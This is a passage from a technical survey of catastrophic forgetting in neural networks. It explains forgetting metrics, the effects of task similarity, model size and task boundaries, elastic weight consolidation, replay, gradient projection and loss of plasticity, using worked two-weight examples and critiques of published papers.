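Ratcliff (1990) found the same problem in *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory*, which tested networks that had to recognise whether they had met an item before. After one pass over new items, both small and large networks forgot much of what they had learned well. The larger networks kept more when they learned items in groups than when they learned them singly, but they still forgot a great deal, and adding hidden units did not help. The networks also became worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people become better at it.

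Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) got much the same result from a similar experiment with a modern architecture. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, they trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the previous ones collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, it forgot nothing, so it had enough capacity for all four tasks.

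### Measuring forgetting

The standard measure compares a learner's final accuracy on each task with the best accuracy it had earlier. Let A(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task k, in a sequence of T tasks. The forgetting of task j is

F(j) = max A(k, j) − A(T, j), with the maximum over k from j to T − 1.

The overall figure is the average of F(j) over all tasks except the last, which is left out because no training follows it. The table below is an invented example with three tasks.

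| Accuracy after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 94% | 92% | – |
| Task 3 | 80% | 60% | 94% |

The best earlier accuracy on task 1 was 94%, and the final accuracy is 80%, so the forgetting is 14 points. On task 2, the best earlier accuracy was 92% and the final accuracy is 60%, so the forgetting is 32 points. The average forgetting over the two tasks is 23 points.

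When researchers measure backward transfer as a difference, they start instead from the accuracy on each task immediately after the learner trained on it. Here, backward transfer is −10 points for task 1 and −32 for task 2, or −21 on average. Accuracy on task 1 rose 4 points while the learner trained on task 2, and the later loss of those points counts as forgetting but not as negative backward transfer.

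The two measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, adapted both to a forecasting problem by replacing accuracy with error. In one run with replay, average backward transfer was positive, at 1.67, meaning the error on earlier tasks had fallen since the model first learned them. Forgetting was also positive, at 0.20, because the error had been even lower at some point in between.

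Neither measure shows whether the learner is any good. A learner that guesses throughout scores close to zero on forgetting because it has learned nothing that it could forget. Average accuracy does not distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a network with the scores reversed. A forgetting score is informative only alongside the accuracies used to calculate it. Unlike the learning efficiency of Geisa and colleagues, it has no separately trained baseline, so it cannot show whether earlier tasks made a later one easier or harder to learn.

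### Which layers forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, investigated where in a network forgetting occurs. They split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, into two five-label tasks and trained three kinds of image network on one task and then the other. Each network had a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and both tasks used the same layers below.

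The layers near the input barely changed during the second task, while those near the output changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. The researchers also took the trained networks and reset some of their layers to the values they had had after the first task. Resetting the highest shared layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, and resetting the same number of low layers restored much less. (A later paper by Lee and colleagues, discussed below, cites this result the wrong way round.)

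Part of the forgetting came from the new head, which starts with random weights. It produces large errors at first, which cause large changes in the layers below that the old task still depends on. The network forgot less when the researchers trained only the new head for a few epochs before training the whole network.

If the lower layers survive, much of what the network learned about the old task may survive too. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field, cites several papers in which a network's internal activations still contained the information needed for an earlier task after its accuracy on that task had fallen. Retraining only the output layers recovered much of the lost performance. Forgetting is still a problem, however, because this retraining requires data from the old task.

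### How similar the tasks are

It might seem that the more two tasks differ, the more one will interfere with the other. The two-weight model shows why this is wrong. Keep task A as it was, and keep (0, 2) as a solution to both tasks, but let the input of task B point in a different direction, at an angle θ to the input of task A. After task A the weights are (1, 1), and the gap between them and (0, 2) is at right angles to A's input. Training on task B closes only the part of this gap that lies along B's input, so the weights move a distance of √2 sin θ. Each unit of movement in that direction changes A's output by √2 cos θ. The error on A is the product, 2 sin θ cos θ, and the squared error is

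sin²(2θ).

This is 0 at 0 and 90 degrees, 0.5 at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, and 1 at 45 degrees. If the inputs point the same way, learning A has already solved B, and the weights do not need to move. If the inputs are at right angles, the weights move a long way, but in a direction that has no effect on A. Forgetting is worst at 45 degrees, the angle in the original example.

Ramasesh and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the last layer of a network by assuming that the layers below stay fixed during the second task. Training on that task can then change the network's output on an old input only to the extent that the old input's features, meaning its activations in the layer below, overlap with those of the new inputs. Without overlap, there is no forgetting. But overlap does not always cause forgetting, since training longer on an identical task does no harm.

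In their experiments on photographs, a network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when its second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. A network that had first learned two animals and two objects together seemed to contradict this, because it forgot more about the objects when its second task was about objects. The researchers' explanation is that the first network had never had to separate animals from objects, so it represented all the images in similar ways, and the animal task was different enough to interfere with what it had learned but not different enough to be represented separately. The second network had learned to represent animals and objects differently, so training on one interfered less with the other.

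They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they added a third label, "other", with assorted images during the first task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and could reduce forgetting. Second, they made the second task by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions.

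Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied forgetting using equations that predict the error throughout training. In their setup, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher, which supplies the correct answers. Each task has its own teacher, so the researchers can set the similarity of the tasks exactly. Each teacher had one hidden unit. The student had two, and a separate head for each task, so it could have represented both teachers perfectly. It still forgot the first teacher, and it forgot most when the two teachers' input weights overlapped to an intermediate degree. When the teachers were identical, the error on the first task rose quickly after training switched to the second, but the student then recovered.

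Lee and colleagues also distinguished similarity in tasks' features from similarity in their readouts, the weights from the features to the answer. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same readout. In their simulations of very wide networks, forgetting peaked lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. A researcher who tests the network soon after it switches tasks may therefore rank the same pairs of tasks differently from one who tests it at the end of training.

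All of this assumes that the tasks' answers are compatible, unlike the contradictory colours on the four corners. If task A required an output of 2 and task B required 0 for the same input, learning B would completely erase what the network had learned for A.

### Model size and pretraining

McCloskey and Cohen, and later Ratcliff, found that adding hidden units did not prevent forgetting. Thirty years later, Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their image networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of about ten. The wider networks were more accurate on each task, but the percentage they lost on the first task hardly changed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) instead reported a "surprisingly significant effect" of width. The disagreement may be partly due to different comparisons. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train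 Large Language Models* (2024), the study that found this effect compared wide networks with deeper ones that had the same number of parameters, so it tested shape more than size.

The effect of size on forgetting became much clearer once researchers used pretrained networks. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks on about 14 million photographs in about 26,000 categories, then trained them on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first half, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. A network without pretraining had lost close to 40% in the group's earlier experiments. Because a network that learns little of the second task also forgets little of the first, the researchers compared the networks over many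 learning rates and stopping points.

Pretrained networks also start out more accurate, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, the researchers stopped training the pretrained networks on the first task once they were as accurate as networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones. Size made no clear difference among the networks trained from scratch, which matched the group's 2020 findings. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that language models also forgot less when they were larger and when their pretraining text was more varied.

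The 2022 paper offers an explanation that fits the two-weight model. In larger pretrained networks, the features of different labels are closer to being at right angles, so training on one label affects the others less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* also reviews work suggesting that pretrained weights lie in flatter regions of the loss, where a change of a given size raises the old loss by less. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires the larger network to store the old task separately.

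Interference also occurs when a network trains on a mixture of tasks and one of them is rare. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on 32 regression tasks. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps between batches. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it while training on the common tasks. Wide networks kept more and built on it with the next batch. The narrow networks failed even on tasks they had the capacity to represent. The researchers argue that a wide network can learn the common tasks so well that their gradients become weak and stop overwriting the rare one.

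Size gives less protection when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, then trained them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. A model that had seen 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at one language whenever it improved at the other. Limited capacity causes this forgetting, unlike the forgetting in the two-weight example. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although replay had a bigger effect than size.

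Longer pretraining led to more forgetting in these experiments. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that it led to less, but they measured how well image networks retained the first of two tasks learned after pretraining, and pretraining had provided useful features for both tasks. The language models here were tested on the pretraining data itself, and the more of it a small model had absorbed, the less room it had for anything else.

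A large model may also forget little because it has had little new training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, in nats, a unit of prediction error. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in the 160-million-parameter model, at its highest learning rate, to 0.10 in the 12-billion-parameter model. But in a run at a fixed learning rate, forgetting in the 12-billion model rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats when the amount of new text increased from 40 million to 160 million tokens. The paper describes forgetting in large models as "deferred rather than absent". Models of different sizes are also hard to compare when their learning rates differ, because a lower rate reduces forgetting by itself, as Marek and colleagues found.

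### The order of tasks and the boundaries between them

In most benchmarks the experimenter decides where one task ends and the next begins. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, tested how much this decision matters. They used a teacher network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path, so the correct answers changed smoothly over time. They divided this path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The student network received 10,000 training examples in total (2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task) and trained for ten epochs on each task without protection against forgetting. At the end they measured its error on every task.

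When the path was divided into more tasks, the student did worse on the parts that differed most from the final task and better on those that resembled it, even if it had learned them much earlier. How well the student remembered a part therefore depended more on its similarity to the final task than on how recently the student had learned it.

Task order also affected which tasks the student forgot. With 50 tasks, presenting them backwards reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any relation between a task's place on the path and how well the student remembered it. The final error rose when the teacher's weights moved farther, which made the tasks differ more. Changing only the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changing its lower layers, consistent with the importance of readouts in Lee and colleagues' work.

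The comparison of 5, 10 and 50 tasks has two limitations. The researchers took the examples for each task from a single point on the teacher's path, so the five-task version left out all the points in between. The student therefore saw different data in each version, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of the task boundaries. The researchers also reported final errors instead of the standard measure of forgetting, so the results do not show how much the student had once learned about each task.

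Moving the task boundaries can change the standard measure of forgetting even when the learner and its data stay the same. Suppose the learner in the invented table above ignores boundaries, and someone relabels its sequence so that tasks 2 and 3 count as one task. The training examples come in the same order, so the final network is identical. But task 1 is now the only earlier task, and nobody tests the learner halfway through the merged task, when its accuracy on task 1 was 94%. The best recorded accuracy on task 1 is therefore 90%, the final accuracy is still 80%, and the measured forgetting is 10 points instead of 23. The measure no longer includes the fall from 92% to 60% on task 2, because that fall now happens within a single task.

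Many methods use task boundaries during training, so moving the boundaries also changes the training. When a task ends, elastic weight consolidation calculates which weights are important, and replay may use the boundaries to decide which examples to store. Filat and colleagues compared four methods on 40 weeks of internet traffic from a Czech university network, divided into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, with the same forecasting model and training budget throughout. The table shows forgetting as the increase in squared error, multiplied by 1,000. A negative figure means the final error was lower than any earlier one.

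| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting (penalises changes in the network's outputs) | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

With 9-day tasks, replay had the most forgetting of the four methods, more than no protection. With 30-day tasks it tied for the least forgetting, and with 44-day tasks it forgot less than half as much as the unprotected model. Researchers who tested only one of these task lengths could have recommended replay or advised against it, depending on which they chose. The amounts of forgetting are harder to compare across columns, because the researchers rescaled the forecast variable separately within each task, so the scale of the error also depended on task length. This affects the change in ranking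 less, since all the methods in a column used the same scale.

Published figures on the same benchmark may differ for the same reason. Korte and colleagues note that researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 labels per task, and often group and order the labels at random for each run. Two papers can therefore both report forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 even though they used different tasks. If one reports 10 points of forgetting for its method and the other reports 20 for a rival, the gap may come from the number of tasks, their similarity or their order.

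Comparisons of forgetting are more reliable within one paper, where every method faces the same sequence of tasks, than between papers, but the ranking of methods may change if the same data are divided differently. To compare forgetting between papers, a reader needs to know which examples belonged to each task, the order of the tasks, when the researchers tested the learner and whether the method used the task boundaries. Final accuracy on a common test set is easier to compare because it does not depend on the task boundaries used for testing, though it still depends on the data, their order and any use the method made of boundaries during training.

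## The trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new tasks

A method that protects old tasks restricts how a network can change, which can make new tasks harder to learn. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described this problem as the stability–plasticity dilemma. For them, a system that learns to recognise patterns must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, but stable enough that irrelevant or often repeated events do not degrade what it knows. Later authors usually use the term for any conflict between keeping old tasks and learning new ones.

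Carpenter and Grossberg's system sorts patterns into categories, each with a stored prototype. When a pattern activates a category, the network compares it with the prototype. If the match is close enough, the network refines the category. If not, a second subsystem suppresses that category, and the network searches until it finds a better match or starts a new category. A single number, called vigilance, sets how close the match must be. Unfamiliar patterns therefore don't overwrite familiar categories, but a network with a fixed number of category units can start new categories only while some of those units are unused.

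A fixed-class learner without spare units has to learn the new task by changing weights that the old tasks also use. It can do this without losing performance only if some hypothesis in its class suits all the tasks and its training method can find that hypothesis. Four of the six families of methods that van de Ven and colleagues list are meant to help find it by changing the training: replay, penalties on changes to the weights, penalties on changes to the outputs, and changes to the optimisation itself.

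### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known penalty on weight changes is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They derived it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let w stand for the weights, and D_A and D_B for the data from two tasks. If the two data sets are independent once the weights are known, Bayes' rule gives

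p(w | D_A, D_B) ∝ p(D_B | w) × p(w | D_A).

The last factor is the posterior from task A, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after the learner has seen A's data. It serves as the prior for task B. A's data appear nowhere else in the formula, so a learner that kept the whole posterior could throw the data away and lose nothing. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns the product into a sum:

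−log p(w | D_A, D_B) = L_B(w) − log p(w | D_A) + constant,

where L_B is the loss on task B.

The posterior of a real network is far too complicated to store, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian whose peak is at w*, the weights after training on A. At a peak the slope is zero, and the first term that matters near it is quadratic:

−log p(w | D_A) ≈ ½ (w − w*)ᵀ F (w − w*) + constant.

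The matrix F describes how steeply the loss on A rises as the weights move away from w*, both singly and in pairs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix for F. Its entry for weights i and j is the average product of two slopes, ∂log p(y | x, w)/∂wᵢ and ∂log p(y | x, w)/∂wⱼ. Near a minimum this matches the second derivatives of the loss, but it requires only first derivatives, which are cheap to compute. They then kept only the diagonal entries, one for each weight, and added an adjustable strength λ:

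L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A. The derivation gives λ = 1 if the losses are sums over examples, but in practice researchers tune λ to set how much the old task counts.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of the handwritten digits in a different fixed way. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task when it trained on the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting, but the network could not learn the second task properly. When the Fisher information set the strength of the penalty on each weight, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in error. They also compared the Fisher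 matrices of pairs of tasks. When the tasks shuffled most of the image differently, the network used different weights for each task in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output.

In a harder test, agents learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. The maximum total score was 10, for playing every game at human level or better. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1, while agents with the penalty learned to play several games. These agents also kept a separate short-term store of recent play for each game they recognised, and a few weights in each layer were specific to one game. The part of the system that identified the game could add a new model when the existing ones explained recent data poorly. Because of these other mechanisms, the experiment does not show how well the penalty would have worked alone.

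### The penalty in the two-weight model

In the two-weight model from the previous section, task A (input (1, 1), target 2) left the weights at (1, 1). Task B (input (1, 0), target 0) then moved them to (0, 1), although (0, 2) solves both tasks.

With half the squared error as the loss, the loss on A is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and all four entries of its matrix F are 1. Elastic weight consolidation keeps the two diagonal entries, so during task B the learner minimises

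½w₁² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²].

w₂ stays at 1 because its slope there is zero. The slope for w₁ is w₁ + λ(w₁ − 1), which is zero at w₁ = λ/(1 + λ). The squared error is then 1/(1 + λ)² on task A and λ²/(1 + λ)² on task B.

| Strength λ | Final weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (0.25, 1) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
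| 3 | (0.75, 1) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Very large | close to (1, 1) | close to 0 | close to 1 |

The hypothesis class contains (0, 2), which has no error on either task, but tuning λ cannot reach it. The square roots of the two errors add up to 1 for every λ, so changing λ to reduce the error on one task increases it on the other. The result looks like the stability–plasticity dilemma.

With the full matrix, the penalty becomes (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is λ times the original loss on A. Both this penalty and the loss on B are zero at (0, 2), so the learner reaches (0, 2) for any positive λ. The off-diagonal entries encode that lowering w₁ does not increase the loss on A if w₂ rises by the same amount. Without them, the penalty treats each weight as if the other were fixed. All the weights that solve A lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, but the diagonal penalty is zero only at (1, 1) and grows equally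 in every direction from that point, including along the line.

The trade-off in the table therefore comes from the diagonal approximation, not from the hypothesis class. Removing the trade-off can take much more memory and computation, because the number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of weights. The small digit network described earlier has 478,410 weights and constants, so the diagonal has 478,410 entries and the full matrix has about 229 billion, or about half that if symmetric entries are stored once.

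A matrix with a simple structure takes much less memory. In the two-weight model, F is the vector (1, 1) times its transpose, so we can store it as two numbers. Such a matrix is called rank-1. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a penalty with a rank-1 matrix for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The saving depends on the model and the task, since a matrix that sums the contributions of many varied examples usually has a much higher rank.

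The quadratic formula is exact in the two-weight model because the output is linear in the weights. In a deep network, even with the full matrix, it is reliable only near w*. A task that requires a large change in the weights may move them to a region where the penalty is a poor estimate of the old loss.

The diagonal penalty also makes the network's weights harder to change as tasks accumulate. Suppose nine earlier tasks were all like A and left the weights at (1, 1). Their penalties add up, so with λ = 1, training on task B moves w₁ only from 1 to 0.9. The error on B is then 0.81, although (0, 2) would still solve all ten tasks.

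### Replay and gradient projection

In the two-weight model, a learner that stores task A's one example and replays it during task B minimises the loss on B plus some multiple of the loss on A. This is the same sum as with the full matrix, so the learner also ends at (0, 2). For a deep network, replay has the advantage of measuring the old loss directly at the current weights, however far they have moved. But it measures that loss only on the stored examples, so it does not protect anything those examples do not represent.

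Gradient projection stores directions instead of examples. Before each step on the new task, the learner removes the part of the step that would change its answers to old inputs. After task A, the stored direction is (1, 1). A plain step on task B would only lower w₁, but removing the part along (1, 1) leaves a step that lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. The weights move along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (0, 2), and the output on A stays at 2. This has the same effect as a full-matrix penalty of unlimited strength.

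In a deep network, the same rule applies to each layer. If a change to a layer's weights is at right angles to every old input to that layer, its outputs for those inputs stay the same, and so do the inputs to the next layer. A layer with 400 inputs has at most 400 independent directions of 400 numbers each, so the learner needs to store at most 160,000 numbers for it. That is about the number of weights between two layers of 400 units, and far fewer numbers than the full Fisher matrix requires.

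The methods give different results when the old task leaves less freedom. Suppose A had a second example, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Only the weights (1, 1) would then fit both of A's examples, but B still requires w₁ = 0, so no hypothesis in the class fits all three examples.

| Method | Final weights | Error on A's first example | Error on A's second example | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
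| No protection | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Full matrix, λ = 1, or replay of both examples | (0.33, 1.33) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Replay of the first example only | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient projection | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This time the hypothesis class does force a trade-off. The full matrix and full replay reach a total error of 0.33, the lowest possible with two weights. Replay of one example loses accuracy on the one it left out. Gradient projection cannot learn B at all, because A's two inputs already span every direction in a model with two weights. In a layer with 400 inputs, the same thing would happen after 20 tasks if each took up 20 new directions. Storing only the directions in which old inputs vary most delays this, but allows some drift in the old answers. Projection also prevents later tasks from improving the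 old answers, because it preserves them whether they are right or wrong.

Replay has no such hard limit, but it must either use more storage as tasks arrive or keep fewer examples of each. A store of 2,000 examples holds 200 per task after ten tasks and 20 per task after a hundred. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks for this reason. A network that generates its own examples doesn't need to store them, but the generator must then retain what it learned from the old tasks.

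Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar (2025), in *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles*, argue that the usual limits on stored examples are a poor basis for comparing replay methods because they ignore model size and computation. A learner would sometimes do better to use the same memory for extra task-specific parts. They also cite an analysis in which several well-known class-incremental methods needed more training updates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than retraining on all the data at every task. They doubt that a ban on stored data protects privacy, since it is sometimes possible to reconstruct training data from a trained network.

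### Loss of plasticity

A network can become worse at learning even when it doesn't have to retain old knowledge. Ashtekar and colleagues describe a measure of this called intransigence. It is the accuracy a reference model reaches on a task after training on all the data together, minus the continual learner's accuracy immediately after learning that task. If the reference model reaches 95% and the continual learner 92%, the intransigence is 3 percentage points. The measure includes any accuracy lost by protecting old tasks, so it does not isolate damage to the network's ability to learn.

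*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) removed that complication by testing each network only on its current task or letting it keep all the old data. In the main experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs, then two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network made 250 passes through them. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

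The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, or worse, at every learning rate tested. The linear network is a useful baseline because its only layer is the output layer, which the researchers reset before each task, so its performance could not deteriorate. In an earlier account of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare reports that the deep networks' accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

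The second experiment used CIFAR-100 and added five labels at a time while the network continued to train on all the earlier ones. More labels make the problem harder, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one retrained from scratch at each stage. The incremental network was ahead at first, but it fell behind after about 40 labels and finished about 5% lower in accuracy, so keeping every example had not preserved its ability to learn.

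The same pattern appeared with a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the standard algorithm adapted worse with each change. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Even when the floor stays the same, a reinforcement learner's data change because its own behaviour changes.

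### Why networks stop learning

Dohare and colleagues found that during the decline, the weights grew larger, the units in a layer became more redundant, and more units became inactive. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero and small changes to its weights have no effect, so their gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. In one experiment with 800 versions of permuted MNIST, up to 25% of the units became inactive in this way. The hypothesis class is unchanged, because other settings of the same weights would still use those units, but gradient descent can no longer reach those settings.

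Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that gradient descent cannot escape from two such states: frozen units, like the dead ones above, and duplicate units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights give identical outputs and receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and function as one unit. Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes networks towards these states because compressing what the units represent helps with the current task.

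They tested the second state by widening trained networks with exact copies of existing units. Neither ordinary training nor Adam, a widely used optimiser, separated the copies. In a simple network, a single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Networks that naturally lose plasticity may contain near-copies instead of exact ones, and the proof does not show how hard those are to separate.

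The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, also relies on randomness. It gives each hidden unit a score u, which it updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights),

where h is the unit's output. From time to time it resets the unit with the lowest score. The unit receives new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero so that it does not disturb the network's answers. Because a new unit would immediately have the lowest score, the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates. Resets are rare: in the CIFAR-100 experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

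With this change, the networks showed no loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and outperformed the other methods on the ImageNet pairs. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component, although in their own experiments a penalty on large weights, with no randomness, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet pairs. On permuted MNIST, the penalty only slowed the decline. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the decline on permuted MNIST worse, even though Joudaki and colleagues found that it can separate duplicate units.

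These experiments also do not show that continual backpropagation retains old tasks without their data. The influence of past outputs on a unit's score halves about every 69 updates. If a unit is vital to an old task but inactive during the new one, its score will soon fall, and the algorithm may reset it. The method restores plasticity without enlarging the hypothesis class, but the network could lose some stability as a result.

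### How general the loss is

Most of these experiments changed the task abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) made task changes gradual by blending the inputs or labels of successive tasks, or by mixing their examples in changing proportions. On four benchmarks, two with images and two with text, gradual change greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. After an abrupt change, starting from the old weights may lead to a poor solution.

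Liu and Mou suggest blending when real changes are abrupt, but this requires data from both tasks at once, so it needs some of the storage that replay needs. Gradual change does not always prevent loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found such a loss in a problem where only one input bit flipped at a time. Their learner had 5 hidden units and had to imitate a network with 100, so it could never settle on one good solution and had to keep revising an approximation.

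Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

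Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. The larger models had first become better at it, with an improvement of more than 1.5% in the largest. The researchers estimated the point at which the decline begins as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks. A model ten times larger can therefore train for about 6.7 times as long before it starts to decline. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested, from a fit with some clear outliers, and the effects were small compared with those in Dohare and colleagues' networks.

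Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so the effect does not require changing tasks. All the models used a standard penalty on large weights, which did not prevent the decline. None of the proposed causes explained it. In the 12-million-parameter model, for example, plasticity kept falling after the share of inactive units had stopped rising. Plasticity loss occurs in modern language models, but its cause is still unknown, and it is unclear how much it matters at the sizes that companies deploy.

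### Whether capacity must shrink

Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) argue in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* that a network's ability to represent new tasks declines when those tasks differ from earlier ones, whatever the architecture or optimisation method. If this were true, every learner with a fixed hypothesis class would eventually fail on a sequence of changing tasks.

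Their measure of capacity is based on loss, so a higher value is worse. For each task k, they take the lowest achievable weighted sum of the losses on tasks 1 to k. They then take Mₖ, the highest of these values so far, and define capacity at task k as

Mₖ + Mₖ₊₁ + … + M_K,

where K is the last task. They say that capacity "diverges" if this total grows without limit as tasks are added.

The total can grow even when the learner is not getting worse. Suppose a learner has a loss of 0.1 on every task, old or new, and each task has a weight of 1. Then Mₖ is 0.1k, and the total from the first task onwards is 5.5 for a sequence of 10 tasks and 21 for 20 tasks. If the weights average the losses instead of adding them, Mₖ stays at 0.1, but the total still doubles from 1 to 2. Any learner with a constant loss above zero therefore diverges by this definition.

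The theorems also rest on restrictive assumptions. One is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights stays above some positive value even at the optimum. This can hold if the best weights lie on the edge of the permitted range, but not in general, because the gradient is zero at an ordinary minimum of a smooth loss. Another is that the loss always responds to small changes in the data by at least some minimum amount. This excludes a learner that fits every task with zero squared error, because the slope of the loss with respect to the data is then zero.

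The proof also has a sign error. Chakraborty and Raghavan show that the change in capacity from one task to the next is at most some positive quantity Q. They then multiply by −1 to get a lower bound on the opposite change, but write the bound as Q instead of −Q. The correct bound adds no information, because the opposite change equals Mₖ, which is nonnegative whenever the losses are. Both theorems about divergence depend on the incorrect bound.

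Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. In one, a small network learned 20 sine-wave tasks, and its loss rose more when successive waves differed more, even with replay. In another, language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters trained on encyclopaedia articles, computer code, scientific papers and books in turn. Their loss mostly rose as the sources changed, though it was lower in the larger model. The researchers measured this loss on general web text, which was not one of the four sources, so a rise could mean either that the model had forgotten something or that the latest source was less like web text. Models of the same sizes that trained on all four sources together had a lower loss by the end, so the architecture could represent a better hypothesis than sequential training found.

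The two-weight model is a counterexample to the general claim. It shows that a fixed hypothesis class is enough for constantly changing tasks as long as one hypothesis in it suits them all. Suppose the input turns by 10 degrees from each task to the next, and the target is always the output that the weights (0, 2) would give. A learner that uses replay or the full-matrix penalty finds (0, 2) after two tasks and makes no errors on any later one.

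## What a learner with a fixed hypothesis class cannot do

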